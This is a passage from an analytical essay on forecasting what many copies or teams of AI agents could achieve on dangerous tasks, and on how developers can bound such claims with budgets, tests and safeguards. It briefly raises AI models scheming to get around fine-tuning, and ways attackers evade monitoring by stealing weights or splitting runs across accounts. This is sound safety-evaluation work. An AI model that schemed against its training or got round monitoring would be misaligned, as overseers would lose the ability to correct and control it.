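The forecasts differ by 6 points at 10,000 agents and by 24 points at a million. The curve with shrinking gains approaches a ceiling of 65.5%, while the last curve, a parabola, peaks at 57.7% with about 32,000 agents. These two curves pass exactly through all three published scores, but that is no evidence for either, because each has three adjustable numbers and could fit almost any three scores.

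The gap matters even more if a claim depends on a threshold. If a program becomes useful once it passes 75% of the tests, reaching that threshold takes about 300,000 agents at 2.44 points per doubling and about 24 million at 1.37 points. Under the last two assumptions, no number of agents is enough.

Starting from smaller teams can also produce a forecast that is too low, which is the dangerous direction. Averaged over all five programs in the experiment, going from one agent to eight added only 0.46 points per doubling. At that rate, 128 agents would score 22.5%, but they scored 28.8%. A tester who stopped at eight agents would have missed two-thirds of the improvement. Going from eight agents to 32 added 2.92 points per doubling, and extrapolating from that would have given a forecast of 32.4% for 128 agents, which is too high. The experiment had no repeat runs, so nobody can tell how much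 of this unevenness is chance.

### More teams of the same size

Extrapolating to more teams of the same size is safer than extrapolating to larger teams, because separate teams are independent. The best-of-N formula that Wang and colleagues use can then be used to forecast the best team's result. On the browser exploit, a single agent averaged 3.75 of the 16 milestones and a team of ten averaged 5.40. The expected maximum of normal draws rises from 2.51 standard deviations above the mean for 100 draws to 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000.

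| Arrangement | 100 agents in total | 10,000 agents in total |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | 5.6 milestones | 6.6 milestones |
| Teams of ten | 6.8 milestones | 8.4 milestones |

Multiplying the number of agents by 100 adds about one milestone when the agents work separately and 1.6 when they work in teams of ten. The formula can't predict the score of a single team of 10,000, because nobody has measured the mean score of a team that size.

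If the scores were normally distributed, reaching all 16 milestones would take roughly 10^30 teams. That number comes almost entirely from the assumed tail, so it would not prove that the milestones are out of reach, though a developer might present it that way. The researchers ran about ten teams, so they have no data on results that occur once in 1,000 teams. The Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives 1 for a perfectly normal sample, gave 0.82 for the single agents' browser scores and 0.90 for the teams'. Even a result close to 1 would describe the bulk of the distribution, not its far end.

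Other assumptions about the tail of the distribution give very different results. Suppose one team in ten reaches seven milestones, and each further milestone is three times as rare as the one before. The best of 1,000 teams would reach about 11 milestones instead of 8.4. If the ninth milestone requires knowledge the model lacks, the best team will stop at eight. And if each team has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an idea that leads to a complete exploit, ten test runs will miss it 99% of the time, while at least one of 1,000 teams will find it 63% of the time.

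### Fitted laws

A more ambitious approach is to fit a formula to results from several team sizes. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) did this for a system Meta built to do machine-learning research. Its agents attempted 30 past competitions from the website Kaggle and were scored by the leaderboard percentile they would have reached. A coordinating program kept a shared collection of solutions and gave each free agent one or two of them to improve or combine.

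Most of the gain from using eight agents came from sharing solutions. After 72 hours, one agent had reached the 63.5th percentile. Eight agents that shared solutions reached the 76.0th, while eight that each started from scratch reached only the 65.2nd. Data on separate agents would therefore have poorly predicted how the team performed.

For N agents working for t hours, the fitted percentile is

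P = 100 · g/(g + 1), with g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1).

Here α, β and γ are constants estimated from the data. The two logarithms mean that each added agent or hour helps less than the one before. The function g/(g + 1) keeps the result below 100.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted the formula to scores from teams of one, two, four and eight agents, and it explained 98% of the variation. But much of that variation comes from time rather than team size, and the formula fits the largest teams less well. The table compares the measured gain from doubling the team from four agents to eight with the gain the fitted formula implies.

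| Hours | Four agents | Eight agents | Measured gain | Gain in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 24 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| 72 | 76.5 | 76.0 | −0.5 | 3.6 |

Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. But the data are also consistent with scores that stop improving beyond four agents. The formula predicts the 89th percentile for 1,000 agents and 72 hours. If scores level off at four agents, the result would instead stay near 76.

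The researchers also tested a forecast. They switched from Gemini 3.0 Pro to the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, fitted the formula to results from one and two agents, and predicted the scores of teams of eight. The typical error was 3.6 percentile points. This is a useful result, but the extrapolation ratio is only four. Two team sizes were also too few to estimate β, which controls the effect of adding agents, so the researchers reused the value from Gemini 3.0, which came from data that included teams of eight. The test therefore shows that the effect of team size carried over from one model to its successor within the same system, but not that tests on one and two agents can predict the scores of eight without earlier data on eight.

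Hambardzumyan and colleagues also required in advance that the formula's score approach 100 as the number of agents or hours grows without bound. A fit can therefore never reveal a ceiling below 100. It also can't describe a task that the model is unable to do, since the formula gives every team a score above zero. This hardly matters for planning research budgets, but an inability argument depends on whether there is a ceiling.

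Even so, this kind of curve can be a better guide than a straight line over a moderate distance. With the time fixed at six hours, the formula has two free parameters, which can be calculated from the pandoc scores for one agent and 128 agents. It then predicts 55.8% for 1,024 agents, 0.8 percentage points above the measured score, and 66.8% for a million agents. One success on one program may be luck. The formula also assumes that scores approach 100%, but so slowly here that reaching 90% would take about 10^34 agents.

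The idea of a law for cooperating agents predates these systems. Qian and colleagues (2025) connected agents in networks, the largest with more than a thousand, and had them pass drafts to one another for revision. They described the quality of the results with a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Wang and colleagues, citing this work, note that scores did not rise steadily with team size.

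A logistic curve is hard to extrapolate from its early part. Two curves could both start at 1% and at first nearly double each time the team doubles, but level off at 20% and 90%. After the team has doubled twice, they would be at 3.5% and 3.9%, a difference that would take a great many runs to detect. After it has doubled ten times, they would be at about 20% and 83%.

### Forecasting from the structure of the task

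A forecaster can model the task itself instead of extending a curve of scores. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) represents a task as a network of steps, each of which can begin only when the steps it depends on are complete. A simulation then assigns agents to the ready steps. Running it with different numbers of agents gives a rough scaling curve without testing real teams of those sizes.

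Such a network provides a firm limit on speed, which fitted curves can't. Suppose a task has 10,000 one-hour steps, and the longest chain of dependent steps has 20 steps. No team can finish in under 20 hours. If agents never sit idle while a step is ready, N of them need at most 10,000/N + 20 hours, so 500 agents finish within 40 hours. Going from 500 agents to a million can at best halve the time.

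The limit is only as accurate as the map of the task. The map may be accurate for a harmless task whose steps are known. But an attacker's agents may find a shorter route than the map shows, and in open-ended research nobody knows the steps in advance. Chai therefore claims only a rough estimate under suitable conditions.

The answer also depends on what counts as success. Chai's simulations measure both the share of steps finished and the highest value among the finished steps. A large team can finish many more steps without finding a better solution. Pal, Wang and Buehler found a similar difference in experiments with agents in a simulated world. Downes (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, quotes their finding that interaction helped most when agents had to build and maintain a collection of technologies, and not when they only had to find a single record-setting object. A curve for one kind of goal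 may therefore be misleading about the other.

### Do large teams cross a threshold?

All these methods assume that performance changes smoothly with group size, but some researchers think a large enough group can do things that could not be predicted from smaller ones. Baronchelli (2026), in *AI: the swarm is here*, argues that interaction changes the system rather than just enlarging it, and asks when a larger population becomes a different kind of system. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that human-level general AI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any single model.

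The most detailed evidence comes from the pandoc experiment and its companion tasks, in which all agents had the same instructions. In teams of eight, agents agreed on how their parts should fit together. In a team of 32, one agent found a counterexample to code that several others had approved, and the group withdrew its approval until the author fixed the problem. With 128 agents, workers chose reviewers by experience, and two workers devised a code-merging procedure that others later adopted. With 1,024, several agents specialized in merging and others in particular technical areas, so one specialist could take over when another failed.

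Cooperation of this kind may be necessary for a thousand agents to work together at all, but it brought no jump in the pandoc score. The gain per doubling fell over the same range where specialized roles appeared. The score might have fallen without those roles, but the experiment didn't test that.

A role can also seem to appear only in large groups because it is rare. Suppose one agent in 200 takes up merging, whatever the size of the team. A team of eight would include such an agent only 4% of the time, while a team of 1,024 would have about five. The role would seem to emerge as the team grew, even though individual agents behaved no differently.

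A deadline can also create an apparent threshold. If a task takes 600 agent-hours and the team has six hours, it needs at least 100 agents, even if they work with perfect efficiency. A pass-or-fail test of teams of 10, 20 and 50 would record only failures. Measuring the share of work completed would show 10%, 20% and 50% for perfectly efficient teams, which would suggest that a larger team could finish.

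Real thresholds are possible too. Suppose each finding that an agent posts has a 0.5% chance of leading any given teammate to a new one. In a team of ten, each finding leads to 0.045 more on average, so the chain soon ends. In a team of 100, it leads to about 0.5 more. Beyond 201 agents, it leads to more than one, and discoveries can keep multiplying, much as an epidemic spreads once each patient infects more than one other person. This growth depends on agents having time to read the findings, though. If each finding reaches at most 100 teammates, it leads to at most 0.5 more on average, so the team stays below the threshold however large it gets.

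### The case for diminishing returns

Sceptics expect large teams to run into limits. One reason is that copies of a model share its weaknesses, so a thousand of them may all lack the same idea. Another is that agents spend part of their effort on coordination. Neither reason quantifies the limit. Shared weaknesses also may not last, because a team can learn things from experiments that none of its members knew at the start.

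In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer and futurist Ramez Naam (2026) responds to forecasts in which huge numbers of AI agents doing research improve AI faster and faster. He distinguishes speed from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to solve harder problems. More agents can solve many problems sooner, but in the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. He therefore doubts that even millions or billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless agents become much better at dividing those problems up. How much better they can get may depend on the problems themselves.

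Naam compares measured curves with those assumed in the forecasts by counting each curve's gain from one agent to ten as one unit. On this scale, a logarithmic curve gains nine units between one agent and a billion, while a curve that grows as N^0.6 gains about 84,000. Naam's own extrapolation to a billion agents is subject to the same uncertainty as the pandoc forecasts. He acknowledges that there are fewer experiments than he would like and that new evidence may change the conclusion.

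The blogger Noah Smith, who republished the essay, finds the argument interesting but isn't sure how much it matters while the underlying models keep improving quickly.

Other writers reached different conclusions shortly before Naam's essay appeared. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats teams as another way to use more computing power on a problem. In Ord's data, a team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well, but could finish in half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents helps as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If that ratio held at every scale, 10,000 agents would perform like one agent given 81 to 625 times as many tokens, a range whose ends differ by a factor of about eight.

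Ord had hoped for a lower figure, because it would have made a runaway acceleration of AI research less likely. His estimate is compatible with Naam's view. Suppose a score rises by a fixed amount each time one agent gets ten times as many tokens. By Ord's estimate, ten times as many agents then raise it by 48% to 70% of that amount. The team's score therefore grows only with the logarithm of its size, as Naam expects, even though its useful effort grows as a power of its size, as Ord finds. They differ mainly on which quantity matters for AI research.

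Clark also thinks returns could improve as agents learn to coordinate, and cites the attack on Hugging Face as a case where a group achieved more than its members would have separately. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he had expected that people would need to design organizations of agents carefully, as they design companies, but he now believes that organizing work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do." If he is right, the overhead of coordinating agents is partly due to the limits of current models. Anthropic's game-building experiment gives this some support, since newer models completed far more of their changes in groups of 80, though largely by avoiding interference with one another's work.

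The distinction between speed and ability is less useful for dangerous tasks than for scientific breakthroughs, because an attacker racing a defender can fail just by being slow. Many attacks also need a lot of competent work rather than a new concept, and Naam agrees that more agents help with such work.

### Measurements that could settle the dispute

Researchers looking for a threshold would have to run teams of perhaps 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on the same tasks, with the same harness and time per agent, and score partial progress. If there is a threshold, the gain per doubling should grow somewhere in that range, whereas under diminishing returns it should keep shrinking.

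Single runs can't show whether results from small teams extend to much larger ones. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, reliably detecting a 3-point difference between two team sizes takes about 16 runs at each size. For teams of 1,024, that means running more than 16,000 agents to get one point on the curve of score against team size.

Researchers could also separate the effects of organization and size. They could assign instances that specialize in merging work to a team of 32, and forbid them in a team of 1,024. If the small team improves sharply, its earlier scores reflected poor organization, and a test on a small team could have revealed the ability. If it doesn't, but the large team fails without its specialists, the benefit depends on size. Researchers could also trace which findings grew out of a teammate's post, to measure how many new findings each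 post leads to and whether that number rises with team size.

Testing Naam's distinction requires comparing teams at equal total effort, with the smaller team running longer. If the smaller team catches up, the larger one was only faster. Hambardzumyan and colleagues made this comparison on a small scale. With 24 hours of total chip time, eight agents were 3.1 percentile points ahead of one. With 144 hours, which gave the single agent six days and the eight agents 18 hours each, the eight were 7.5 points ahead. On these competitions, sharing seems to have improved the quality of the solutions as well as the speed, whereas Ord's team of four needed twice the tokens just to match one agent. Nobody has published the same comparison for a team of a thousand.

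## What should a developer test and claim about many copies?

An inability argument has to name the population of copies it covers. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) describe a developer's choice between making a sweeping claim with little confidence in the argument behind it and making a limited claim with more confidence. A limited claim about a population might be that an attacker who spends up to a certain sum on copies of the model, without safeguards, has at most a 5% chance of completing a given task.

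### Setting the population from a budget

Every copy costs money to run, so the attacker's budget limits N. A developer could work out the limit as follows.

1. Choose the attacker. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns what a "well-resourced team" could do with a model, such as a program with millions of dollars. Suppose the developer allows for $1 million of spending on computing.
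2. Estimate the price of a full-length run. AISI's long hacking runs cost around $10 on average.
3. Divide the budget by the price. The attacker can afford 100,000 runs.
4. Add a margin for the period the claim covers. If the price of a run could fall by two-thirds in that time, N rises to 300,000.

The attacker could also buy fewer, longer runs. If $10 pays for 50 million tokens, a billion-token run costs $200, and $1 million buys 5,000 such runs. AISI cites a test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software and made progress that earlier models could not make. A claim should therefore give the total budget as well as the number of copies. Rate limits and account bans don't lower N here, because they are safeguards.

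To estimate N for its own use of a model, a developer can start with its hardware. A cluster that runs 50,000 copies at once, for six hours each, completes 200,000 runs a day, or 73 million a year. The yearly total is the right N for independent attempts, but a team on that cluster can have at most 50,000 members at a time.

Direct testing supports claims only about attackers with small budgets. A tester needs about 58 failed attempts for every copy the claim covers, so a developer that spends $1 million on one task and sees only failures can cover an attacker who spends about $17,000, or $5,700 with the threefold margin. Covering an attacker who spends $1 million would cost $58 million per task, even without the margin. To make claims about richer attackers, a developer needs a forecast or a good reason to believe that the model can't do the task at all.

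### Designing the test

Before adding copies, testers have to decide how long each one should run. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model still reaches harder tasks when given more compute. If it does, the runs are too short.

The table shows a possible design for one task, with each team four times as large as the one before. Every copy gets a full-length run, so the total budget grows with N, as an attacker's would.

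| Arrangement | Sizes | Runs at each size | Copies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent copies | Up to 1,024 | One pool, regrouped for smaller sizes | 1,024 |
| One team | 4, 16, 64 and 256 | 16 | 5,440 |
| Several small teams | Up to 16 teams of any size above | Same team runs, regrouped | None extra |
| One large team, held out | 1,024 | 4 | 4,096 |

The design uses 10,560 copies, which cost about $106,000 at $10 per copy. Results for several small teams need no extra runs because separate teams are independent. For example, 16 runs with teams of 64 also show how well the best of two, four or 16 such teams would do. Each team size is four times the one before, so it is easy to see whether each increase adds more or less than the last.

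A developer can test a forecast by fitting a curve to scores from smaller teams, recording its prediction for 1,024 copies, and only then running teams of that size. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of four runs has a standard error of 1.5 points. Four runs would probably reveal a forecast error of 6 points, but could easily miss an error of 2 points.

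That check also extrapolates by a factor of only 4, while a claim about 100,000 copies extrapolates by a factor of about 100 from the largest team. A harder check is to predict the largest team's result from sizes 1, 4 and 16 alone, a factor of 64. If the method fails this check, the developer has no reason to trust it at 100,000 copies. Passing would show only that the method worked once on one task, so the developer should repeat the check on several tasks before relying on it.

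### Reporting the result in three parts

Singh and Singh recommend that evaluators report direct estimates, identified intervals and model-based forecasts separately, and publish each forecast with its record on held-out data. For the earlier example of 100 attempts at each of 100 dangerous tasks, with one success in total, a report about 10,000 copies per task could look like this.

| Part of the report | Copies per task | Share of tasks solved |
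|---|---|---|
| Measured directly | 100 | 1% |
| Interval without a model of task difficulty (95% confidence) | 10,000 | 0.03% to 99.6% |
| Forecast from a Beta distribution with a = 0.01, b = 58 | 10,000 | 5% |
| Forecast from a Beta distribution with a = 1, b = 9,900 | 10,000 | 50% |

The interval comes from Singh and Singh's cruder bound for limited samples. Both forecasts fit the data about equally well, so if a developer published only the 5% figure, it would mostly reflect the developer's choice of distribution.

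The interval is even less informative for one large team. It runs from the expected result of many small teams to a perfect score, and any tighter range is a forecast.

The directly measured part has to describe the whole setup. As Singh and Singh point out, a different prompt, run limit or scoring program changes the success probability p, so without these details a reader can't tell what the 1% refers to.

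### Learning from partial progress

When no run succeeds, the number of steps each run completed still gives some information. Suppose an attack on a network takes 32 steps. Of 1,000 runs, 100 get past step 8, 10 get past step 16, one gets past step 24 and none finishes.

The lack of successes shows only that p is probably below 0.3%. The step counts suggest that nine in ten runs that start a block of eight steps fail to finish it. If this also holds for the last block, p is 1 in 10,000. The table shows how this estimate changes if the last block is easier or harder than the others.

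| Chance of completing the last eight steps | p for the whole task | At least one success among 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 99.3% |
| 10%, as in the earlier blocks | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% |

So partial progress helps only if the steps no run has completed resemble the ones some runs have. The rate for reaching step 24 is also based on only one run, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

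Testers can start 300 fresh copies from the state the best run reached, which replaces part of the assumption with a measurement. If all 300 fail, the chance of finishing from that state is probably below 1%. Without this shortcut, it would take about 300,000 full runs to get 300 copies to that state. As in other milestone tests, the shortcut works only if other copies would reach step 24 in a similar position.

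Step counts can mislead in other ways. If the model finds a route that skips half the list, its count may be low even though it came close to the end. A larger team may also raise the average by getting more copies past the easy early steps, without any copy getting closer to the end. Testers should therefore publish how many runs reached each step as well as the average.

### How much elicitation is enough?

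A tester who runs thousands of copies with a poor harness may learn less than one who runs a few with a good one. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) gave a model with only 1.2 billion parameters a small program containing nine planted flaws. With a full harness, including pattern matching, prepared inputs and a crash detector, the system found all nine. Without the hand-built parts, the model triggered none of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for two.

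This is an extreme case. The researchers had tuned the harness on the same nine flaws, and it relied almost entirely on conventional tools. An inability argument concerns what the model adds, so testers should also run the harness without the model. If it still finds most of the flaws, those findings are little evidence of what the model can do.

Riegler and colleagues also cite evidence from AgentFlow, a much stronger system. With the model held fixed, success on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80% across publicly ranked harnesses. AgentFlow searches for better harnesses automatically, and with an open model it found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used web browser. The project used 192 graphics chips for seven days, which would cost about $97,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The attacker with $1 million could therefore pay for such a search and still run 90,000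 copies at $10 each.

The developer should therefore put at least as much effort into the harness as the attacker in its claim could. Even then, it can't be sure that it has found the best harness, so Riegler and colleagues argue that developers should publish their results as a lower bound on capability and disclose how they elicited them.

A margin on N can also cover some improvement in the harness, because tripling a small p has almost the same effect as tripling the number of copies. But these changes multiply, so if runs cost a third as much, a better harness triples p and the attacker's budget triples, together they use up a 27-fold margin.

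A new model can exceed any such margin. In Anthropic's Firefox test, p rose about 90-fold from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, if the two models made a similar number of attempts.

The shape of the curve can change too. AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra computing. It estimates how long a human would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases that time from roughly 2 hours to 14. Yet newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A developer therefore can't update an old curve by multiplying it by a constant, and has to measure each new model.

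When the harness changes, the developer can first rerun the smaller team sizes, which takes little compute. If the scores rise by more than the margin allows, the old claim no longer applies. If they don't, the new harness could still improve large teams in particular, for example by reducing conflicts between agents, so the developer should also rerun a large team from time to time.

### What would overturn the claim

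A defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports a claim. Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist of defeaters for inability arguments about cyberattacks. It covers faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, gaps in coverage and cognitive biases. The table applies six entries from the checklist to a claim about many copies.

| Doubt | How it could overturn the claim |
|---|---|
| Shifting definitions | The tests cover single copies, but the claim is about a "system" that can include teams. |
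| Circular reasoning | The developer fits a curve that has to level off, then cites the plateau as evidence of a limit. |
| Unknown attacker abilities | The attacker steals computing power or has a better private harness. |
| Interactions with other systems | Copies build on progress that earlier copies, or other models, left on the target. |
| Confirmation bias | The testers chose unusually hard proxy tasks, so even a large population fails them. |
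| Overconfidence | The forecast worked at a ratio of four, and the developer trusts it at 100. |

In the method Barrett and colleagues use, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it targets unsupported, along with every claim that rests on it. One serious unresolved doubt about the attacker's budget would therefore undermine the conclusion, even if the testing was excellent.

Small doubts about each part of a claim also add up. Barrett and colleagues calculate that if an argument has seven independent parts that must all hold, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each. A population claim easily has seven such parts: the attacker's budget, the price of a run, the proxy tasks, the harness, the independence of the copies, the scoring and the forecast. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole is about 70%.

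Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate how likely eight defeaters of Goemans and colleagues' cyber argument were to hold up. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, play a panel of experts from various fields. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the defeaters, and 19% for the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning. Ten repeats gave similar figures, which Barrett and colleagues count in the method's favor. But copies of one model share errors, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. The recommendation to have outsiders look for defeaters is better supported, because a developer's own staff have reasons to want the argument to succeed.

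### What the developers' frameworks require

Developers wrote most of the existing rules themselves. Since Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, which have influenced laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests that approximate everything the attacker in a threat model could get out of the model, using the highest settings, a version that almost never refuses and the best available harness. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, and reassesses a model if a significant change in its deployment makes the old report inapplicable. One threshold concerns scale, because a model counts as High risk in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. But the rules for measuring capability don't specify a number of attempts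 or copies, require tests of teams or provide a method for extrapolating to larger populations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was coming.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 requires a risk report every three to six months, covering threat models, test results and safeguards. Its main sections contain no rule on parallel attempts, teams or extrapolation either.

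Anthropic has nevertheless treated parallel attempts as part of elicitation. In the policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) lists problems it found in 2024, including evaluations that lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N". It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. It also wrote that it couldn't use its techniques to confidently predict results across the sixfold "scaling buffer" in its earlier policy, and that quantitative predictions might become necessary. That buffer concerned more powerful models rather than more copies, but predicting results is similarly difficult in both cases.

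OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It shows how one company applies the Code rather than what the Code requires of every developer. OpenAI again treats elicitation as a lower bound and adds safety margins. It has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. The sections on assessing risk list the scaling of attacks among the cyber risks but give no population size.

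In that framework, OpenAI commits to documenting the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk may stop holding. A population claim would benefit from a similar list, which could include a price per run below a stated figure, a harness that triples the success rate, or the first use of a team larger than any tested.

EU law may also not clearly cover people who build harnesses. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's obligations for the most capable general-purpose models, and it can evaluate those models itself. But Riegler and colleagues argue that the Act has no clear role for someone who builds a harness around another company's model. Under Commission guidance, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing that trained the original.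 A harness uses no training computing, so a company could turn one copy into a team of thousands without reaching that threshold.

### Are claims about large populations still worth making?

Many developers can no longer make an inability argument for the abilities that worry people most. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out such capabilities in its Astra model. Less than a month later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An inability argument for that model therefore fails whatever N the developer chooses. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required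 more subjective judgment than it would like.

Critics can add that a figure such as "$17,000 and a 5% chance" looks more precise than it is. Goemans and colleagues avoided numerical risk thresholds in their template because linking test results to them would suggest more rigor than current methods have. Riegler and colleagues accept that restricting access is a rational precaution when a developer can't establish an upper limit on what others will get out of its model. On this view, developers should spend their money on safeguards. OpenAI is already doing so, and Constantin estimates that its new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing.

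Safeguards don't cover every case, though. A developer can't monitor or recall copies of a model once it has released the weights, so evidence about what those copies can do matters more. Cost-bounded claims are also useful for assessing the risk from attackers with little money. Anthropic's policy distinguishes individuals and fairly small teams from well-resourced programs, and many more people can spend $5,000 than $1 million. If a developer can show that the poorer attackers would almost certainly fail, it can concentrate its safeguards on the richer ones. It should still treat the claim as temporary, since it may not hold for the next model.

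Safeguards can also make a population claim cheap enough to test. Suppose monitoring reliably stops an attacker within 500 runs. Covering 500 copies takes about 29,200 failed attempts per task, which cost $292,000 at $10 each. Covering 100,000 copies would cost $58 million. The argument now depends on the safeguards as well as the model's inability, so it fails if the attacker steals the weights or spreads the runs across accounts that the monitoring doesn't connect. But the developer no longer needs a forecast for 100,000 copies, and a red team can test the 500-run limit by trying to exceed it.
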